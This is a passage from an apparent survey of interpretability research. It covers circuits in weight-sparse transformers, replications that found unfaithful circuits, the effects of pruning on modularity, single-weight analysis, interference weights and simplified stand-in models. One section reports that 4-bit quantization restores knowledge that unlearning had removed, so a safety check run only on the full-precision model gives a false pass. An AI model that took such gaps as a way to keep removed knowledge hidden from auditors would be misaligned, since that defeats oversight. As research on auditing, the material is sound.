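3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the indicator as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its kind.
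4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

Some evidence for this account comes from ordinary training text, where the channel the head writes to is also positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node because it was unusually clean.

They also tested the account's simplifying assumption that the head's query is constant. Fixing the query at one value across the training data raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing the head's output. So the assumption is mostly right, but it raises the loss about 18 percent as much as removing the head's output does.

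### A correct prediction about long lists

The bracket-counting task provides better evidence because the circuit led to a prediction about the full model. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested inside another list. In the circuit, an attention layer averages a bracket signal over the whole context and represents nesting depth by the size of one channel's activation.

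An average over the context falls as the context gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, and the model closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.075 and one otherwise. With 20 tokens of context, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model is right in both cases. With 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the model closes one bracket too few.

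Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists on the unpruned model, and it did close too few brackets. The errors varied with the activation of the channel they had identified. They also made the model close too many brackets by putting a misleading comment before a flat list. The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so it isn't specific to sparse ones.

This prediction is evidence for the method because pruning rewarded good performance on the task, not predicting the full model's errors. An unfaithful circuit could have led to the same prediction by luck, but that is much less likely than an unfaithful circuit achieving a low task loss.

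The readable account covers only part of the circuit. It includes 6 channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, but leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues also simplified the circuit by removing one attention layer's contribution to the depth channel and enlarging another layer's contribution to compensate. Because rescaling a node can hide superposition, they checked that the two contributions were redundant. Replacing the first contribution with a multiple of the second raised the loss by 0.0007, while zeroing the first raised it by 0.004.

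A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type from it. The researchers call this account partial, and they doubt that either this circuit or the bracket circuit would be easy to understand without examples from the task. An auditor who doesn't know which behavior to look for can't supply such examples.

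### A replication that found misleading circuits

Three months later, Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reported a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but four further checks suggested that they didn't describe what the model does.

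One check used a nonsensical task. The ordinary version is to predict a pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the altered version, the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate on the altered task. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

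The mask can achieve this because so many combinations of nodes are possible. In a network with 20,000 nodes, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 10. Earlier work that Drori mentions found masks that made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. Part of the nonsense circuit may still be faithful, since it has to detect a name's gender and the model does represent that. The invented part would be the route from gender to "is" or "when". The nonsense circuit is also three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who finds a 30-node circuit for a new behavior has no way to know that a faithful one would need only 10.

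Another check showed that the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task gets the pronoun right but omits the step in which the full model finds the name. All the circuit's attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for the head, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. Averaging over all the tokens still transmits mainly the name's gender, because the circuit's value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words.

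Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning:

- One node is negative on female names in the pruned model. In the full model, it is positive on male names.
- Another shows the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence in the pruned model and suppresses "him" when that name is female. In the full model, its activation there doesn't depend on the first name.
- A third separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model doesn't predict which kind of sentence it is.

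An auditor who labeled these nodes from their activations in the pruned model would describe that model accurately, but not the original. Comparing each node's activations before and after pruning takes little work and would have caught all three.

### The same training score, opposite behavior

The last check used a simpler version of the name-finding task, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The pruning prompts always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second name. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

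| Names, in order | Correct pronoun | Rule based on the first name | Rule based on the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

Counting only "him" and "her", the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89 percent when the genders differed and 81 percent when they were the same. Drori ran pruning 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a low loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had apparently captured only the rule based on the second name.

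He concludes that the full model must use the first name. The 81 percent shows that the first name dominates, but the model could also have a weaker pathway based on the second name, which would help when the names' genders differ and hurt when they match. The misleading circuits would then be real parts of the model, just as the expense model in the invented example did check the amount of each claim. An auditor who relied on these circuits would still predict the wrong pronoun for most same-gender prompts.

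Because the runs varied, someone who pruned only once could have obtained either kind of circuit, and couldn't have told which from the score on the pruning task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two such circuits barely overlap.

### How LayerNorm amplifies the surviving nodes

LayerNorm may explain how so few nodes can produce such confident answers. Removing most of a network's nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the final LayerNorm then scales up whatever is left.

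For example, suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that raises the correct logit, for a total of 10, and everything else in the stream adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 100. The combined vector has length √(10² + 100²), or about 100.5, so after it is rescaled to length 1, its component in the correct direction is about 0.10. Now suppose pruning keeps 2 of the 20 nodes, which add a total of 1, and reduces everything else to length 2. The combined vector then has length of about 2.24, and its component in the correct direction after rescaling is about 0.45, so the two remaining nodes have a larger effect on the output than all 20 had before.

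To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, recorded the number each LayerNorm divided by, and made the pruned model divide by the same number. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, which suggests that much of the earlier circuits' performance had come from the amplification.

Freezing the scales this way didn't reliably produce faithful circuits. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts than before in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. He found this surprising and suggests luck may have played a part, because he tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs.

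Gao and colleagues used a version of LayerNorm that rescales without recentering, so amplification could occur in their circuits too. Mean ablation probably limits it, because the removed nodes still add their average values to the residual stream. But the step that rescales a circuit's final logits can also turn a weak signal into a confident answer.

### How far the criticism reaches

The main difference between the two studies is the type of ablation. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, and he used zero ablation in all his later checks. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would have grown to about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post reported that zero ablation had generally given larger circuits in their experiments, so which method gives smaller circuits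 may depend on the model. Nobody has shown that the circuits in the original study fail the same checks.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly by arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. This is plausible for an arbitrary set of removed nodes, but the optimizer selects which nodes to remove and can find the rare sets whose removal helps. The nonsense task shows that such sets exist under zero ablation. The optimizer can search for them under mean ablation too, though there may be fewer to find.

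They also argue that activation patching between paired prompts would miss more than mean ablation does. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would make the nodes that carry the name look unnecessary, while mean ablation shows that the circuit needs them. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

The original study doesn't claim that its circuits are fully faithful. They fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is true. Drori considers that test promising but perhaps too strict. Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate.

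He also tried a simpler measure, checking whether a circuit contained the 20 nodes whose individual ablation hurt task performance most. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and hard to interpret, and he suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit that omits them might still describe the computation correctly.

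He criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. A better method might find faithful circuits in the same models. The claim that sparse models contain smaller circuits would then need retesting, because all the measured sizes come from the pruning method he criticizes.

Comparisons between circuits can also mislead. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two transformers that predict the next step of a short logical proof, one dense and one in which 75 percent of the weights are zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit overlapped a lot. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance. The two models therefore looked similar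 largely because of the tie-breaking rule, which most readers would never notice.

Some of their circuits did pass a more demanding test. The test was to ablate, in a sparse model, the nodes that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for the single rules. Accuracy fell on the proofs that combine rules and changed little on the single-rule proofs, as expected if those nodes help combine rules.

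Even faithful circuits from sparse models would not directly explain the dense models that people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain the most advanced models completely. To get around this, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. As with the directions that Makelov and colleagues studied, changing the output this way doesn't establish that the dense model normally uses the direction they changed.

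### Testing single weights on ordinary text

A circuit describes a model on one task, and a weight in the circuit may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead studied when a single weight matters across the kind of text the model was trained on. They tested weights from the feed-forward layers of four models, including a sparse model from each of the two earlier studies.

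For each weight, they set it to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers measured how much of the damage disappeared when they restored the weight only where the rule applied (the recovery) and only where it did not apply (the inverse):

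score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If restoring the weight where the rule applies undoes 80 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 10 percent, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9 (1 minus 0.1). A rule needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. It also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would get a perfect score while explaining nothing.

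They then tested each weight's best rule on text that had not been used to write or choose the rule. The strictest measure required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (about 99% zeros) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (about 98% zeros) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
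| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The first column alone would have overstated the dense models' success, much as ten sentences from one dataset made BERT's neurons look meaningful. Nearly all of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, while a substantial part of the sparse models' successes remained. The sparse models also kept their advantage when each of four language models wrote the rules, although the absolute rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points.

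These results support sparse training, and they don't depend on pruned circuits. Every test ran the full model with one weight changed, so masking could not have created a new mechanism from the model's parts. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test.

Looking at weights also revealed details that a neuron's label omits. One neuron in the stories model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "said". Some of its input weights matter on those verbs, but others matter on "thought" and "believed", where they lower its activation, and several respond to commas and periods. The label "speech verbs" describes the sum of these effects but little of how the neuron computes it.

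Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules could not express, since the rules could use only nearby tokens and could not depend on, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. For example, one weight in the quote-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early, so its importance depends on whether a string is already open. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

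A rule that passes the test predicts when a weight matters but does not show what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew all their samples from text similar to the models' training data, so they did not test whether the rules hold on other kinds of input. The long-list experiment went further on that point by using a circuit to predict where the full model would fail.

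## Pruned networks: modular weights, unchanged decisions, and what small weights carry

Training a weight-sparse transformer from scratch takes far more computing power than training an ordinary one. Deleting most of an existing model's weights to get a readable network would take much less. Engineers already delete weights to make models smaller and faster. They also call this pruning, but it permanently sets weights to zero, whereas the search for a circuit leaves the model's weights unchanged.

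Pruned networks look tidier because their weights divide more cleanly into modules. But Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that a pruned image classifier's decisions depend on as many units as before pruning, or slightly more. The deleted weights also mattered a great deal for particular classes, although each weight had looked unimportant.

### Measuring modularity from the weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each point is a neuron and the strength of each link is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. An algorithm sorts the neurons into groups, usually 12, and is designed to keep strong links inside the groups. The paper measures the quality of the grouping by its "cut", which is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's link strength that leads outside it.

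Suppose there are two groups. The links within each group add up to 4, and the links between the groups add up to 2. Counting each internal link from both ends, each group's total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Links to the other group make up 2 of that 10, a share of 0.2, so the cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

A low cut doesn't show that training produced modules, since any network with few or very unequal weights is easier to divide. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the cut again. In one experiment, they pruned ten small digit classifiers to 90 percent sparsity and divided each into ten groups. All ten classifiers had a lower cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, 6.69 on average against 7.42. Dividing these cuts by ten shows that, on average, 67 percent of a group's link strength led outside the group in the trained networks, compared with 74 percent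 in the shuffled ones. The difference is reliable but small, and an earlier paper by the same team, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Zhang applied this measure to DeiT-III, a transformer that cuts an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and assigns the image to one of 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it multiplies, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights. The pruned model is then trained further to recover accuracy.

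Zhang's "modularity gap" is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real weights. The gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after pruning to 70 percent sparsity, and 1.03 at 90 percent. With 12 groups, the average share of link strength leading outside a group was therefore about 2, 4.5 and 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies.

Much of the increase reflects which weights pruning deleted. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, the gap at 70 percent sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Pruning also produced more tiny groups. Those with less than 1 percent of a layer's units made up 41 percent of all groups at 70 percent sparsity, up from 20 percent before pruning, so some of the added modularity may come from small fragments breaking off.

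### Making circuits comparable

To test whether pruning had simplified the model's decisions, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. Each circuit is a small set of the model's 74,160 nodes that still reproduces whether the model predicts that class when all other nodes are mean-ablated. Simpler decisions should have circuits with fewer nodes or fewer nodes shared with other classes.

Zhang used a learned mask to find the circuits, as Gao and colleagues did. But the search method itself can make two models' circuits differ in size, so Zhang added three controls.

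The first control makes each circuit reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct labels can follow rules that the model doesn't use. Zhang searched for circuits that assign images of one class to an unrelated class, and the resulting circuits did so on 92.9 percent of new images. Drori's nonsense task gave a similar result, but Zhang replaced removed nodes with averages (mean ablation) instead of zeros, so mean ablation doesn't prevent the problem. In the model pruned to 90 percent, circuits trained on the correct labels recognized their class better than the full model did (90.4 against 82.6 percent).

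The second control, the LayerNorm clamp, prevents LayerNorm from amplifying the nodes that remain. Every LayerNorm divides by the larger of the full model's scale and the circuit's own scale. If the full model's scale is 10 and the circuit's scale falls to 2 after nodes are removed, the circuit still divides by 10. Always using the full model's scale, as Drori did, made training unstable here, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

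The third control compares circuits that imitate their models equally well, since a circuit can be smaller just because it is less accurate. Zhang trimmed every model's circuit for a class to the smallest size that reached a common level of Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model predicts "alligator" for 10 of 100 images. A circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, but κ is 0 because chance agreement is also 90 percent. Correcting for chance matters most at 90 percent sparsity, where models often fail to predict the class at all.

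To separate the effect of pruning from that of the further training, Zhang also gave an unpruned copy of the model the same training. Zhang then compared the pruned models with both this copy and the original.

### No simpler decisions

The table shows results for the original model and two pruned models. The shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90 percent of a model's class circuits.

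| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, share of the model's remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shared core relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Across four pruned models, circuits grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison, further training alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70 percent added another 0.58. The pruned circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original ones, so a weight count alone would suggest that they had shrunk. But the models as a whole lost weights at a similar rate, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

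The evidence that circuits didn't shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew. None of Zhang's alternative settings produced a statistically clear decrease, but removing the LayerNorm clamp changed the estimates from slight growth to slight shrinkage, and they were too uncertain to tell which is right. Pruned models are also more fragile, so their circuits may need extra nodes just to withstand ablation. When Zhang mean-ablated a random 10 percent of the nodes, the original model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the models pruned to 70 percent kept about half, and those pruned to 90 percent kept almost none. When removed nodes took their values from other images instead of averages, one model pruned to 70 percent still had larger circuits than the original, but the difference at 90 percent was no longer clear.

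Even the order of the training images affected the comparison. The circuits of one 90 percent pruned model appeared 6.1 points larger than the original's when the search was given all images of a class before any others, but 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled. A circuit with 15 percent of the nodes has about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read it the way people read the quote-closing circuit.

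The unpruned control also changed the conclusions about single neurons. Zhang measured how well important neurons in the last layer separate their class from other images, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The score fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.773 in the copy that Zhang trained without pruning, and fell less, to 0.791, after pruning to 70 percent and further training. Without the control, the drop in the pruned model would have looked like damage from pruning.

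Attribution maps mark the pixels that supposedly drive a prediction. A pruned model lost confidence faster than the original when the marked pixels were deleted, which normally indicates a good map, but it also did so when random pixels were deleted. The maps' advantage over random deletion shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 at 90 percent sparsity.

Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights lets a network organize its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized. This would explain why Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and Zhang didn't. The explanation is untested, and Zhang studied only two models, both image classifiers.

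### Modules without specialties

The modularity gap measures structural modularity, which depends only on how the weights connect units. It does not measure functional modularity, which is the degree to which different tasks use different parts of the network. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modules in the graph sense are not necessarily modules in the engineering sense. A network could consist of two well-separated halves that both take part in every task.

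Filan and colleagues found some connection between modular weights and separate computations. They trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the network had to give the last digit of the pair's sum, so processing the two halves separately would help. In the other, both digits were the same and the network only had to name that digit. Networks trained on sums were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, though not in absolute terms. Separate computations can therefore make weights more modular, but this doesn't show that a network with modular weights is doing separate computations.

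Several experiments that Zhang discusses suggest that modules in a network's weights often don't specialize in separate functions. Béna and Goodman built toy networks out of modules and found that the modules specialized only when there were extremely few connections between them. Golechha and colleagues trained image classifiers to have clustered weights. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes. Csordás and colleagues measured function directly by learning a separate mask over the weights for each subtask, which shows whether two subtasks need the same weights.

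Some language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Recent measurements only partly support the idea, suggested by the name, that each expert handles its own subject, such as law or biology. Such specialization would let an auditor study a behavior by studying its expert.

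*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. It also cites 2025 studies in which single experts handled unrelated things and routing matched human subject categories only weakly. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), each expert in an ordinary model also processed a mixture of domains. A training objective that rewarded divergence made each expert concentrate on particular domains, so specialization is possible but not automatic in this architecture.

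How much specialization researchers find also depends on the model and the threshold. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as specialized if the router's average weight on it shows a relative difference of more than 0.1 between Hebrew and English. By this measure, 56.2 percent of the experts in a Qwen model were specialized, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold is fairly lenient, since an expert can meet it and still process plenty of text in both languages.

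*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searched the experts for neurons associated with only one domain. In every layer and domain examined, some experts held more than their share of these neurons, and the router preferentially sent those experts tokens from that domain. These experts also served other domains, so labeling an expert with one domain can be statistically correct and still omit much of what it does.

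The tokens an expert receives also don't show what it does with them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures routing specialization (based on which tokens the router sends to an expert) separately from functional specialization (based on which tokens the expert's output makes more likely). For example, an expert might receive mostly legal text but make only punctuation more likely.

### Small weights with large effects

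Deleting the smallest weights can change a network's decisions, because a weight's contribution to the next unit is the weight multiplied by an activation. A weight of 0.02 on an activation of 50 contributes 1, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on an activation of 0.5. The effect on behavior then depends on later layers. If one class leads another by 0.8 and these contributions reach the final scores unchanged, deleting the 0.02 weight can reverse the decision, but deleting the 1.0 weight can't. If the unit's output has no effect on later layers, deleting either weight leaves the decision unchanged.

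Wanda takes activations into account, but only their typical size on a sample of images, so it can underrate a weight whose activation is large on one rare kind of image. Scoring weights one at a time also misses the combined effect of removing thousands of weights whose small contributions add up to something important.

Zhang's restoration test measured such combined effects. Zhang pruned the original model to 70 percent sparsity without further training, so that all the damage came from the deleted weights. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored deleted weights inside the class's circuit to their old values and measured how much of the drop in the class's log-probability this undid. The circuit came from the unpruned model.

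| Weights restored | Damage undone, Wanda | Damage undone, smallest weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the class's own circuit | 93% | 81% |
| Equally many, in other classes' circuits or among random nodes | at most 42% | at most 42% |

Accuracy fell most on American alligators, from 92 to 48 percent. It returned to 92 percent when Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit, although this reversed only 79 percent of the drop in log-probability.

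Zhang tested whether the circuits simply contained the more important of the deleted weights. The test restored weights from outside the circuit that matched the circuit's own weights in layer and pruning score. With exactly equal numbers in every category, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 percent of Wanda's damage, while restoring the outside weights undid 8 percent. Choosing weights by their importance for the class worked better than matching them this way, but the best such method undid only about 65 percent.

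The right-hand column of the table is the clearest evidence about small weights, because every weight restored there had been among the smallest in the model. However, each restoration involved a large group of about 3 to 3.5 million weights, roughly 4 percent of those in the model's main layers. The results show that the circuits contain weights their classes depend on, but not what those weights compute.

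### What compression damages and what it brings back

Zhang's test helps explain the older finding that compression can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while sharply reducing accuracy on a few classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several sparsity levels to distinguish the effects of sparsity from differences between training runs. They counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the model's overall accuracy.

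| Weights deleted | Average accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Their test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, so about 50 classes would appear in the last column by chance. The result at 30 percent is therefore weak, but those at 70 and 90 percent are far too large to be due to chance. Some classes did relatively better after pruning, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

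Hooker and colleagues also identified images for which the pruned models' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned models. At 90 percent sparsity, these made up about 10 percent of the test set. They were already hard for the unpruned models, which got only 40 percent of them right. In a study with 85 participants, people judged that 20 percent of these images had a wrong or inadequate label and 59 percent showed several objects, compared with 9 percent and 40 percent of other images. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore occurs when pruning changes the prediction for an image that has no single right answer.

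Further training after pruning can also change a model's accuracy on individual classes. In Zhang's results at 70 percent sparsity, this accuracy varied about as much from the training alone (a standard deviation of 5.3 points) as from the pruning on top of it (5.7 points).

Language models show a similar pattern across tasks. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that small weights carry knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They varied difficulty in six ways, such as giving a model fewer worked examples, offering more answer options, or surrounding the answer with more text that the model had to search. In most experiments, they deleted more and more of the smallest weights without retraining. The 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna could lose 14 percent of its weights without scoring lower on a multiple-choice test when it was given five worked examples, but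 the same deletion lowered its score when it was given none.

Some of these comparisons are more convincing than others. A model that has forgotten everything still gets about half of two-option questions right but only a quarter of four-option questions, so the same loss of knowledge looks worse on the supposedly harder version. Lengthening the text around the answer avoids this problem and gave the same pattern.

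Yin and colleagues also tested whether the small weights mattered for their values or only as extra weights to adjust. They let deleted weights grow back during later training on a task, but these models still performed worse than models that had kept the original values. Freezing the small weights at their original values did little harm, and on easier tasks, 90 percent of the weights could stay frozen without any loss in performance. The original values evidently held something useful that this amount of training didn't recover.

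Compression can also bring back behavior that developers tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as copyrighted books, while keeping its other abilities. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values, so the model needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average before quantization. They retained 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits, while quantization to 8 bits changed little.

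The explanation is that unlearning makes only small changes to the weights, which rounding can erase. In a simple scheme with N bits, the allowed values are a distance Δ apart:

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.56 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5. With 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, 3 becomes about 3.1 and 5 becomes about 4.7, so most of the change survives. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of size δ smaller than Δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ. A change of 2 therefore has an 8 percent chance of crossing a boundary with 4 bits, and always crosses at least one with 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026), a later paper on unlearning that survives quantization, gives the same explanation.

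Small changes to the weights matter here, whether the weights themselves are large or small. The model still contained the knowledge, and many slight adjustments together kept it out of the answers. An auditor who tested only the full-precision model would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

Larger changes survive rounding but do more harm. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate only in the parts of the network most relevant to the material. For one method, the quantized model's score for reciting the novels fell from 66 to 0, but its score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53 to 43. With another method, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer trivia questions.

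### Weights that may be noise

Despite these findings, an auditor may be able to ignore some weights safely. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give a reason to think that many connections between features are noise, which they call interference weights and attribute to superposition. In the toy network that stored five features as a pentagon, reading the features back out gives a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and about 0.31 to each neighbor, even if the two features are unrelated. The 0.31 is a real connection, but the network would do as well or better without it.

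In a more realistic toy model, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so an auditor could not separate them with a size threshold. The two also seem to overlap in a language model that Anthropic had studied earlier. Olah and colleagues think auditors can probably ignore interference weights when judging a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced and say the idea needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. If so, an auditor concerned about deliberate attacks could not ignore these weights.

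Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to make its feed-forward layer more readable, then computed the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and output logits, about 331 million in total. They estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions and, for samples of connections, whether removing the connection made the predictions worse.

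For the input token "IN", the largest direct connection to the output favored "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection made predictions worse whenever it affected them. Other parts of the model usually overrode it. An auditor who read the largest weights would have found a strong but meaningless rule. For a feature that detects Chinese text, however, the largest connections were useful and easy to interpret. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size.

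Ranking connections by their effect on predictions worked much better than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 percent while raising the model's average loss by about 0.01 nats. Yet nearly half of all sampled connections helped on average, if only slightly, so removing the ones that didn't help would still leave tens of millions to interpret.

This doesn't contradict the results on pruning, because the connections in this experiment are products of several of the model's weight matrices, and removing one is not the same as deleting one of the model's own weights. An average can hide concentrated damage here too. A rise of 0.01 nats in the average loss could mean that every prediction gets very slightly worse, or that the loss rises by 10 nats on one token in a thousand, which would make the correct answer there about 22,000 times less likely.

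## Stand-in models that reach the right output by another route

Researchers can leave a model's weights intact and build a simpler stand-in for one of its parts. The original part is often too complicated to trace. For example, a single feature may affect many neurons in a feed-forward layer, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. If a sparse network turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs, an auditor can trace features through that network instead.

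A stand-in model can produce the same outputs as the original through a different computation, just as two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps. If it does, it may also behave differently from the original on inputs that nobody tested.

### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small transformers. One two-layer model had to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. After "( [ ] {", for instance, the only correct closing bracket is "}". The model's first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used this depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

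Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention head in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most in 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering replaced each query and key with the nearest of a few typical vectors.
- One-hot attention put all the attention on the highest-scoring token.

On new sequences with familiar bracket patterns, keeping only four of the 32 dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged. On unfamiliar patterns, the full model was still almost always right, but the reduced and clustered versions often disagreed with it, so an auditor who relied on them would have underestimated the model. The version with one-hot attention matched the full model well on unfamiliar patterns. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, the full model was right about 75 percent of the time and the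 one-hot version did slightly better, so an auditor who relied on that version would have overestimated the model.

The reduced and clustered versions seem to have kept coarse information but lost finer distinctions. One prominent direction encoded whether the depth was odd or even. When these versions attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the right one.

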